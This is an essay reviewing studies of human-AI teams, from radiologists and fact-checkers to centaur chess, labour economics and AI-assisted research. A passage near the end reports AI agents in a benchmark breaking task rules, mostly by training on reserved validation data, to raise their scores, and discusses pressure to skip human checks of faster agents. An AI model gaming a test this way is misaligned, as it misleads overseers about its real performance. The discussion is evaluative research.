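In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether professionals use good advice well by asking 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions, or both. The AI had learned only from images, so the history gave the radiologists information the AI lacked. Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced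 chest specialists, because many of the conditions the radiologists assessed have no definitive test.

Their main measure of ability is the probability that someone rates a randomly chosen patient with the condition as more likely to have it than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own assessments scored 0.88, so using both could improve on the AI alone.

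The radiologists did not achieve this gain. With the AI's help, their assessments moved about 18% closer to its predictions but on average became no more accurate. They improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. Most of the radiologists would have done better by copying the AI, even though many of them had useful information that it lacked.

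Goh and colleagues found a larger gap with a language model in a randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have rejected good answers, and they may also have asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did when testing it alone.

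Both experiments used AI that is now old. The X-ray system was an image classifier from 2019, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since the trial. Newer systems should do better alone. But the radiologists had trouble combining two sources of evidence, and a more accurate AI would not automatically solve that.

### How people misuse advice

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) classifies each case by whether the human's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision are right. If the human keeps any answer that the AI agrees with, only four of the eight possible combinations affect the comparison.

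| Human at first | AI | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | right | rejected wrong advice |
| right | wrong | wrong | accepted wrong advice |
| wrong | right | right | accepted right advice |
| wrong | right | wrong | rejected right advice |

The team beats the AI if it rejects wrong advice more often than right advice, and it beats the human if it accepts right advice more often than wrong advice. Synergy requires both conditions. The first is the override model from chess, with all mistakes counted equally.

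The hotel reviews show how hard that condition can be to meet. If the human's and the AI's errors were independent, the two would have disagreed on about 48% of the reviews, and the AI would have been right in 69% of those disagreements. The team's overall accuracy was also 69%, which would mean that participants picked the right side in only about 60% of the disagreements. For the bird images, the same calculation gives 86%, compared with 61% if participants had always trusted themselves.

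Campagner and colleagues also analysed seven clinical cases and describe what they call a "dominance trap". When the AI was much stronger, people corrected it less, and the team missed corrections that would have helped. A stronger AI can therefore reduce the human's contribution because it makes fewer mistakes and because people are less likely to challenge the ones that remain. Seven cases are too few to show how common this is.

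#### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, show people accepting wrong advice. They reanalysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people judged the sentiment of texts or answered logic questions. Some of them saw an AI's answer with an explanation but could not ask it anything. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The teams still did better on average than either the person or the AI alone, because the AI was right often enough. They gained only 21–38% of what they could have gained by always choosing the member who was right. When Riedl and Weidmann allowed for the choice of questions, the teams' advantage held for sentiment but not for logic.

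People also reject correct advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 people to each classify 30 statements as true or false. For each statement, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, which the researchers had adjusted so that, for example, about 80% of statements rated at 80% were true. When the estimate was close to 0% or 100%, people would have done better by following it. They were too sure of their own judgment, and 29% of the statements they rated as definitely false were true.

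They also worked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when its estimate was near 1 than when it was 0.5. But this had only a small effect on the quality of their own information, and their own overconfidence explained almost all of their failure to follow the AI.

#### Counting the same evidence twice

The radiologists made a less obvious mistake. They treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues describe how a person should combine the two with odds. If *p* is the final probability of disease, then

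$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log L + d\,\log O$$

where *O* is the odds the person would give without the AI and *L* is the factor by which the AI's prediction should change them. Someone who weighs the evidence correctly has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts in *L* only what the AI adds to their own information.

Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1, or 75%. Taken by itself, the AI's prediction would multiply the odds by 4, but it is based mostly on the same shadow, so suppose it should multiply the radiologist's odds by only 1.5. The odds then rise to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. A radiologist who treated the prediction as separate evidence would count the shadow twice and get 12 to 1, or 92%.

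The radiologists also gave the AI's prediction too little weight, so *b* was smaller than *d*. With *b* at 0.5 and *d* at 1, the radiologist in the example would arrive at 6 to 1, or 86%, so the two mistakes partly cancel out. A radiologist who only underweights the AI moves in the right direction and stops too early, so its advice never makes their decisions worse. But a radiologist who double counts can go past the correct probability and change a right decision to a wrong one.

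In the fact-checking experiment, people gave about the right weight to the AI but too much weight to their own information. The cause of the mistake therefore seems to differ between tasks, or between professionals and members of the public.

Economic models now include double counting, in which a person treats information they share with the AI as independent evidence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), the AI's ability and how much its knowledge overlaps with the person's determine whether its help improves or impairs the person's decisions, and whether the team can beat both members. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) also includes how much the person trusts the AI. Centaur operators may have made the same mistake when they took agreement between similar engines as independent confirmation.

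### When it is better to divide the cases

If people misuse advice, it can be better to give each case to one member. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the rule for the fact-checking task. Let *x* be the AI's estimate that a statement is true, and *V*(*x*) the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing that estimate. Copying the AI gives an accuracy of *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The best available accuracy is therefore

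$$W(x) = \max\{V(x),\; x,\; 1-x\}$$

People did worse than GPT-4o when *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69, so the AI should decide those cases. Between those values, people did better. At *x* = 0.5, they were right 62% of the time, while GPT-4o could only guess. People could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't, which probably explains much of their advantage.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without the AI | 67.3% (predicted) |
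| The AI | 73.3% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.8% (predicted) |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 75.1% (predicted) |

In a second round with new participants, every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. There was no clear difference between the last two arrangements. Dividing the cases produced nearly all of the gain, and showing people the AI's estimate on the difficult ones added almost nothing.

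For the X-rays, Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. This is because the radiologists did not combine the prediction correctly with their other evidence. If they had, the best arrangement would have sent them many more cases together with the AI's prediction. A radiologist who used the prediction correctly could never do worse than the AI on average, because they could always copy it, so the only reason to exclude them would be the cost of their time.

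Dividing cases between a human and an AI works when the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and the human can add something where the AI is unsure. Experiments provide limited support for this idea. The 2024 meta-analysis included only three experiments that assigned parts of a task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 update, teams with some division of labour did better relative to their stronger member than other teams did, though they may have differed in other ways too. Chess is harder to divide because the moves depend on each other.

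A formula can also combine the two judgements. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) reports that combining them helped more when the partners differed more in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. The gain rose from 2.1% for the most similar pairs to 5.8% for the least similar. In the fact-checking experiment, however, an optimal formula did no better than letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and people decide the rest.

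#### The same people with a stronger AI

The fact-checking data also allow something close to the crossover experiment missing from chess, in which the machine improves while the human stays the same. Agarwal and colleagues kept their estimate of how people respond to AI predictions and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. In the best arrangement, people would still decide some statements, but far fewer than with GPT-4o, and accuracy would be only negligibly higher than if the AI decided everything.

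So in about two years the human contribution to this task fell from nearly 2 percentage points to almost nothing, much as it did in chess. The later figure is a calculation, since nobody repeated the experiment with the new model. It assumes that people would do as well as before on statements to which the AI gives the same probability. The statements that a better model still can't classify confidently may also be harder for people, which would make the human contribution even smaller.

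### Teams that still beat both members

The most detailed three-way comparison from 2026 found that people working with an AI model did better than either the people or the model alone. Riedl and Weidmann analysed how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two models. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. GPT-4o alone scored 71%, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, scored 39%. Working with GPT-4o improved people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama improved it by 16.

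The GPT-4o result goes against the split in the 2024 meta-analysis, because the AI was the stronger member. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann attribute the gain to the conversation, in which people can ask for clarification and point out errors. But a conversation may also give the model several attempts at a question, and a program that repeatedly prompted it to check its work might achieve part of the gain without a person.

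Skill at working with the AI overlapped only partly with skill at solving the problems alone. People who were better at working out what the AI knew got more from it, but they were no better by themselves. This resembles the weak link between chess ratings and centaur results, and gives some support to Kasparov's claim that working well with a machine is a separate skill. But both models date from 2024, and if a model answered nearly every question correctly, even people with that skill could improve little on its answers.

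*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports another success. A conventional algorithm recommended how much stock to order, and then a person, a language model, or the model followed by a person made the decision. The model and person together scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of the other two. This gain of about 10% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment shows that a person can add something to an algorithm and a language model, but it tested only three patterns of demand, and the human-only group also had the algorithm's recommendation.

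### Is complementarity a useful measure?

All these comparisons test whether the team beats its better member. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that this should not be the standard for judging a team. They object that the measure has little theory behind it and can be calculated only when the right answers are known, so it can't tell a doctor whom to trust with the next patient. They add that it considers only relative accuracy, so two poor performers can meet the standard by doing slightly better together, and that it ignores the size of the gain and the resources needed to achieve it.

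They also argue that the measure fails completely when an AI never makes a mistake. No team can beat that AI, so complementarity is impossible. Yet a person who always follows it will always be right, and a patient would have every reason to accept the result.

Ferrario and colleagues would keep the measure but treat past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a particular way of working is reliable, alongside evidence about fairness, training, monitoring and how the team copes with changes to the AI. Campagner and colleagues accept much of this, but their conditions for synergy partly supply the missing theory. Riedl and Weidmann defend measuring synergy because it separates real contributions from copying the AI's answers.

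The two sides are mostly answering different questions. A patient wants to know whether a diagnosis is reliable, and a reliable team need not be better than its AI. A hospital deciding whether to keep a radiologist involved in every case needs to know what the radiologist adds, which requires comparing the team with the AI alone. However, Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who prevents a few very serious errors can be worth including even if the team is less accurate on average than the AI.

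The strongest objection is that the definition ignores the size of the gain and the effort it takes, and this applies to chess as well. A centaur that is one Elo point better than its engine after months of preparation meets the definition as fully as one that is 100 points better. The possible gain also shrinks as an AI approaches perfection, just as draws compress a rating lead. In the fact-checking experiment, the best arrangement with GPT-4o was less than 2 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, and people spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement they checked.

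## How far does the chess result apply to jobs?

Whether a small gain is worth a person's time depends on pay and prices as well as accuracy. Writers on the economy drew contradictory lessons about this from chess before most of these experiments took place.

### Two predictions from one game

Tyler Cowen's *Average Is Over* has a chapter called "The Freestyle future". In an interview that Farnam Street quotes, the host calls freestyle chess "a nice potential template for future human interaction". Cowen thought people would do well if they could apply technical knowledge to practical problems, so not everyone would have to become a programmer.

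Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT made a similar argument. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2011), they call for strategies that let workers "race ahead with machines instead of racing against them". They use freestyle chess as the main example in a chapter of career advice in their later book, *The Second Machine Age*. They recommend working on ideas, broad pattern recognition and complex communication.

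In an early review, *You can't run with the machines*, a programmer objected that this advice described what computers could not yet do and gave no reason to expect that to last. The reviewer called running with the machines "a temporary strategy at best". Brynjolfsson and McAfee knew how quickly descriptions of what computers cannot do go out of date. Their 2011 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Winning the Race With Ever-Smarter Machines*, begins with two economists who argued in 2004 that computers could not easily replace truck drivers. That year, the most successful driverless vehicle in a 142-mile desert race failed within eight miles. By 2010, Google was testing driverless cars on public roads.

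Gwern Branwen was harsher in a 2018 comment, accusing Cowen and Kasparov of encouraging complacency about unemployment, because engines were obviously going to keep improving until the human became a liability. He called chess and Go "not very comforting precedents". The more general claim that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than ten years appears in the headline that avturchin gave the comment, but not in the comment itself.

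The accusation is unfair to Cowen, who had raised the possibility in the book itself. In his 2013 post on Marginal Revolution, he imagined someone who trains to help a computer read medical scans. This person adds value for thirteen years, though improving on the computer takes longer each year, and then one day they add nothing. Cowen remained more hopeful than Branwen. In Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018), he called human-machine chess "a loser right now" but thought it might return once several programs as strong as AlphaZero disagreed about moves and needed a person to judge between them. He drew the economic lesson that a job eliminated by automation can later come back. Human-machine chess has shown no sign of returning, and by 2024 Cowen was writing that programs did the judging.

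A reader replied to Branwen that games with limited options and full information are weak evidence about human work as a whole. Branwen answered that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have generalised from chess either, back when they liked the result. That is a fair criticism of them, but it doesn't defend his own inference, because if chess is a poor guide to work, it supports neither his prediction nor theirs.

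A single clear case disproves the optimists' general rule that a person with a machine beats the machine alone, but it would take many cases to show that such partnerships always end quickly. How far the chess result applies to a particular job depends on whether the job shares the features that made the human operator unnecessary.

### What chess leaves out

Each side in chess plays one move per turn, so overriding the engine helps only if the operator's move is better than the engine's. But most workplaces have more than one task to do. While a machine drafts one contract, a person can draft another, and the second contract is worth having even if the machine would have written it better.

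Being second best is also worth little in chess, where a slightly inferior move can lose the game. But a plumber who is slightly slower than the best in town still gets paid. Some markets are closer to chess. According to the same review, *The Second Machine Age* describes a digital economy in which even a close second is left far behind.

The goal of chess never changes and every game has a clear result, so developers can quickly test a change to an engine by having engines play millions of games against each other. In a job, somebody has to decide what the customer or employer wants, and it may take years to learn whether a decision was good. This slows the machine's improvement, but also makes it harder to notice when the person has stopped contributing.

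The best chess engine is free to download and runs on a laptop. Developers can copy other AI systems just as easily, but each running copy of a large model needs expensive computing power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a research project in which AI agents used about $18,000 of computing over 800 hours of work, or about $22.50 an hour. At that price, it still matters which tasks the agents work on.

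### How a worker who is worse at everything can still add output

The economic principle of comparative advantage explains why a person can be useful even if a machine is better at every task. Suppose a firm with one machine and one employee processes insurance claims, and each claim needs one report and one check.

| | Reports per hour | Checks per hour | Finished claims per hour, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
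| Machine | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Person | 2 | 6 | 1.5 |

The machine is 30 times as fast as the person at reports and five times as fast at checks. If the person does only checks, they complete six an hour, while the machine writes 24 reports in 24 minutes and does 18 checks in the other 36. Together they finish 24 claims, four more than the machine alone. The person adds more than the 1.5 claims they could finish by themselves because they do the task where the machine's advantage is smallest.

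This works because machine time is scarce. The six checks would take the machine 12 minutes, so an hour of the person's work is worth 12 minutes of the machine's. If an hour of machine time costs *r*, the most the firm would pay the person per hour is

$$w_{\max} = r \times \frac{6}{30} = 0.2\,r$$

When the machine costs $100 an hour, the limit on the person's pay is $20 an hour. That limit falls to $2 if cheaper computing cuts the machine's cost to $10 an hour, or if the cost stays at $100 but the machine becomes ten times faster at both tasks. The person still has a comparative advantage in checking, but $2 an hour is not enough to live on.

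If machine time is the main cost of processing a claim, lower prices partly offset the lower wage, because claims also become ten times cheaper and an hour's pay still buys four of them. The person would be no worse off if everything they bought fell in price at the same rate, but rent and food probably won't, and data centres may compete with households for land and electricity. Computing could also stay expensive if people keep finding new uses for it. Comparative advantage by itself therefore doesn't determine whether wages rise or fall.

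It also doesn't guarantee that adding a person helps. If explaining each claim to the person or correcting their work takes the machine two minutes, that uses up all 12 minutes the person saves. If it takes longer, the firm finishes fewer claims than the machine would alone, which is the workplace version of a negative centaur margin.

The example doesn't apply to the choice of a single chess move. The firm can add the person's checks to the machine's, but a centaur has to play either the operator's move or the engine's. Comparative advantage did apply to the analysis before the move, when an operator could save the engine time by entering a promising line by hand.

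But more hardware could save the same time. If an operator in 2014 helped as much as about 60% more computing power, as the estimated 30-point margin implies, someone who cared only about the result would have paid the operator no more than that extra computing cost for one game. On the ordinary desktop computers most entrants used, that would have been very little for several hours of skilled work.

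### Bottlenecks, signatures and audiences

A job is usually a bundle of tasks, and a machine may speed up some of them much more than others. If a share *s* of the working time goes to tasks that the machine makes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If a machine does 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole job gets done about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, the job would get done only 5 times faster, because the remaining 20% would still take as long as before.

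People who can do the remaining tasks may therefore become more valuable as the machine improves. Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that people stay indispensable and keep their bargaining power when AI enables them to do things they could not do before. But this lasts only until a machine can also do the bottleneck task, and then their value can drop suddenly, as it does for Cowen's scan reader. Their value also depends on demand. If customers want no more of the product than before, a firm whose workers become five times as productive needs only a fifth as many of them.

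The gains may also go to a fairly small group. *A New Useless Class?* predicts that teams of humans and AI will create new jobs, but that most of these will require a lot of expertise and so may not help unskilled workers who lose theirs. It uses chess as an example of how even the expert jobs might gradually disappear.

The law can also keep a person in a job, for example by requiring a licensed doctor to sign a prescription or a licensed engineer to approve the plans for a bridge. Employers then pay the person partly to be answerable for the decision, and would have to even if the machine decided better alone. A rule in correspondence chess has a similar effect, since players must decide their own moves however little they add to the engine's. Such protection lasts only as long as the rule does, and one person may be able to approve the work of many machines.

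Sometimes customers want a person to do the work. Engines have been stronger than the world champion for about twenty years, yet professional chess continues, and its tournaments forbid engine help. Spectators want to see what people can do by themselves. The large freestyle tournaments, where the moves were better than in professional games, have disappeared. Engines still play each other, but play that combines humans and engines has survived only in correspondence chess.

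Musicians and athletes may be in a similar position to chess players, and so may some carers and teachers, if it matters to people who is helping them. But this is a limited source of employment. Only a few top players can live on tournament prizes, and in work such as writing insurance reports, customers aren't paying to see human skill.

### Software engineering

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has reportedly compared programming today to the centaur phase of chess. His company has published unusually detailed figures about its own engineers.

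By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If output did rise fourfold, Amdahl's law implies that AI sped up at least three-quarters of the work staff did before they had it.

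These figures all compare engineers who use Claude with engineers who don't. They are evidence of augmentation but not of synergy. To find out whether the engineers still improve Claude's work, Anthropic would have to compare engineers using Claude with Claude working alone on the same projects.

Some of its other data provide indirect evidence. Engineers have been correcting Claude or taking over from it less and less often. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In the remaining 24%, Claude either needed correction or did not clearly succeed. However, another copy of Claude judged these sessions, and the mix of tasks may have changed.

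Anthropic also ran a test similar to measuring a chess operator's overrides. It found 129 moments in research sessions when the researcher took the work in an unhelpful direction, showed various models only the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A Claude judge that could see how the session turned out preferred the suggestion of the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. It preferred the suggestion of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

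Anthropic had selected moments when the researcher chose badly, so this result does not show that the model had better judgement overall. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If these two rates held everywhere, the model would make the better suggestion more than half the time only if researchers chose badly in over two-thirds of cases. A researcher who knew when they were about to choose badly could gain a lot by letting Claude decide at those moments. But those moments are as hard for a researcher to recognise as an engine's rare mistakes were for an operator.

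Claude can produce code faster than people at Anthropic can review it, so human review now slows the company down. Anthropic has added an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. People had let all of these bugs through, but the automated reviewer would have missed most of them too, which is a reason to use both for now.

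### Research

Models have improved fastest at research tasks that resemble chess. Anthropic gives each new model some code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. The goal is fixed, and the model can measure its progress in minutes. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

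*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models could also decide which experiments to run. It gave 24 experts and 20 models eight AI research problems, with at least two experts on each. The expert or model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code. Everyone had the same computing budget. The best expert attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) as the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach a given score. The model's cost per run was about a thirtieth of the experts' average.

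That is better judgement than many people expected of a model, but the problems were fixed in advance and deliberately easy to check. The experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The comparison therefore shows that Opus 5.5 could replace an expert on these tasks, but not whether an expert could have improved its choices.

A judgement about whether a problem is worth working on can't be scored as quickly as a chess game. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a model. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart, which left 92 pairs of proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of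 these pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

With so few pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the model may have done little better than guessing, though it probably did worse than the researchers. The scores measure agreement with experts, not how successful the projects would have been. Before the discussions and filtering, agreement among the researchers was only 53%. A commenter on the announcement of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. The researchers and the model might both do better with more effort.

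*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' ideas with what researchers went on to publish. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields. The proposals often covered the same broad topics as the papers of 2026, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Since a proposal might match no paper because it was more original, experts also reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which was which. In their ratings, the proposals trailed the papers most on expected success, and the ideas that appeared in no human paper did worst.

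Models can still make major discoveries, such as one in theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero, and the standard method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem asks for the distance between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the standard method takes about *n*³ steps. Many researchers had based their work on the assumption that nobody could lower these exponents. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lower them to 1.9992 and 2.9995 with an algorithm that Claude discovered.

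An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. Claude instead found the algorithm in a session with no further human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had earlier tried similar approaches without success. After Anthropic shared the result with them, they simplified and strengthened it, connected it to known results and worked out further consequences. Claude helped them with the writing and checking, and later verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

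Claude had the central idea, and the two researchers mainly made it easier to understand and use. This reverses the division of labour in early centaur chess, in which the human supplied the strategic idea and the engine checked it. In November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) built on this work in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, which gives a different algorithm for 3SUM that takes about five pages to explain. They also refuted a related hypothesis about sums of *k* numbers for odd *k*, a case of a question that Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open.

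The human work clearly added something to Claude's original result. It is less certain that people were necessary, since nobody has reported asking Claude to simplify and extend the algorithm alone for the same length of time. But unlike a chess move, which can win without anyone understanding it, a proof also has to be useful to its readers, and other researchers are well placed to judge what they find clear.

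### Setting goals and checking conduct

An operator in centaur chess could do little besides improve the engine's output, because the rules set the goal and the tournament software rejected illegal moves. In other work, people may also decide what the machine should do and check that it behaves acceptably, and a centaur margin does not measure either role.

In an Anthropic research project that cost $18,000, AI agents studied whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers.

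People can choose goals badly, and a model may eventually be better at predicting which projects will succeed. That would weaken the case for relying on human advice about research, but it would not settle whose interests the research should serve. A person using an AI system can ask for its recommendation and still make the decision, as an employer can with a more knowledgeable adviser.

An AI agent can raise its score by breaking the rules, so its conduct needs to be checked. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor examine every submission in their experiment and confirmed the flagged cases themselves. The most common violation was training on data reserved for validation, which the rules of every task prohibited. They found no cheating in the submissions that determined the current leading models' scores.

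The people who discarded forbidden submissions could only lower the model's measured score, so judged by centaur margin, they were useless or harmful. A better measure would count the violations they caught, the harm this prevented and the good work they delayed. Checkers can fail on this measure too, if they approve almost everything or cannot understand what they are reviewing. The use of an AI auditor also shows that machines can take over part of the job.

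Neither role guarantees much employment. Anthropic expects a company of 100 people to be increasingly able to do the work of 1,000, and one person can set goals for many agents. Competition may also make it harder for employers to keep checking carefully. If a machine becomes ten times faster, an hour waiting for human approval delays ten times as much work, so an employer has more reason to skip the check even if the machine is no more trustworthy.
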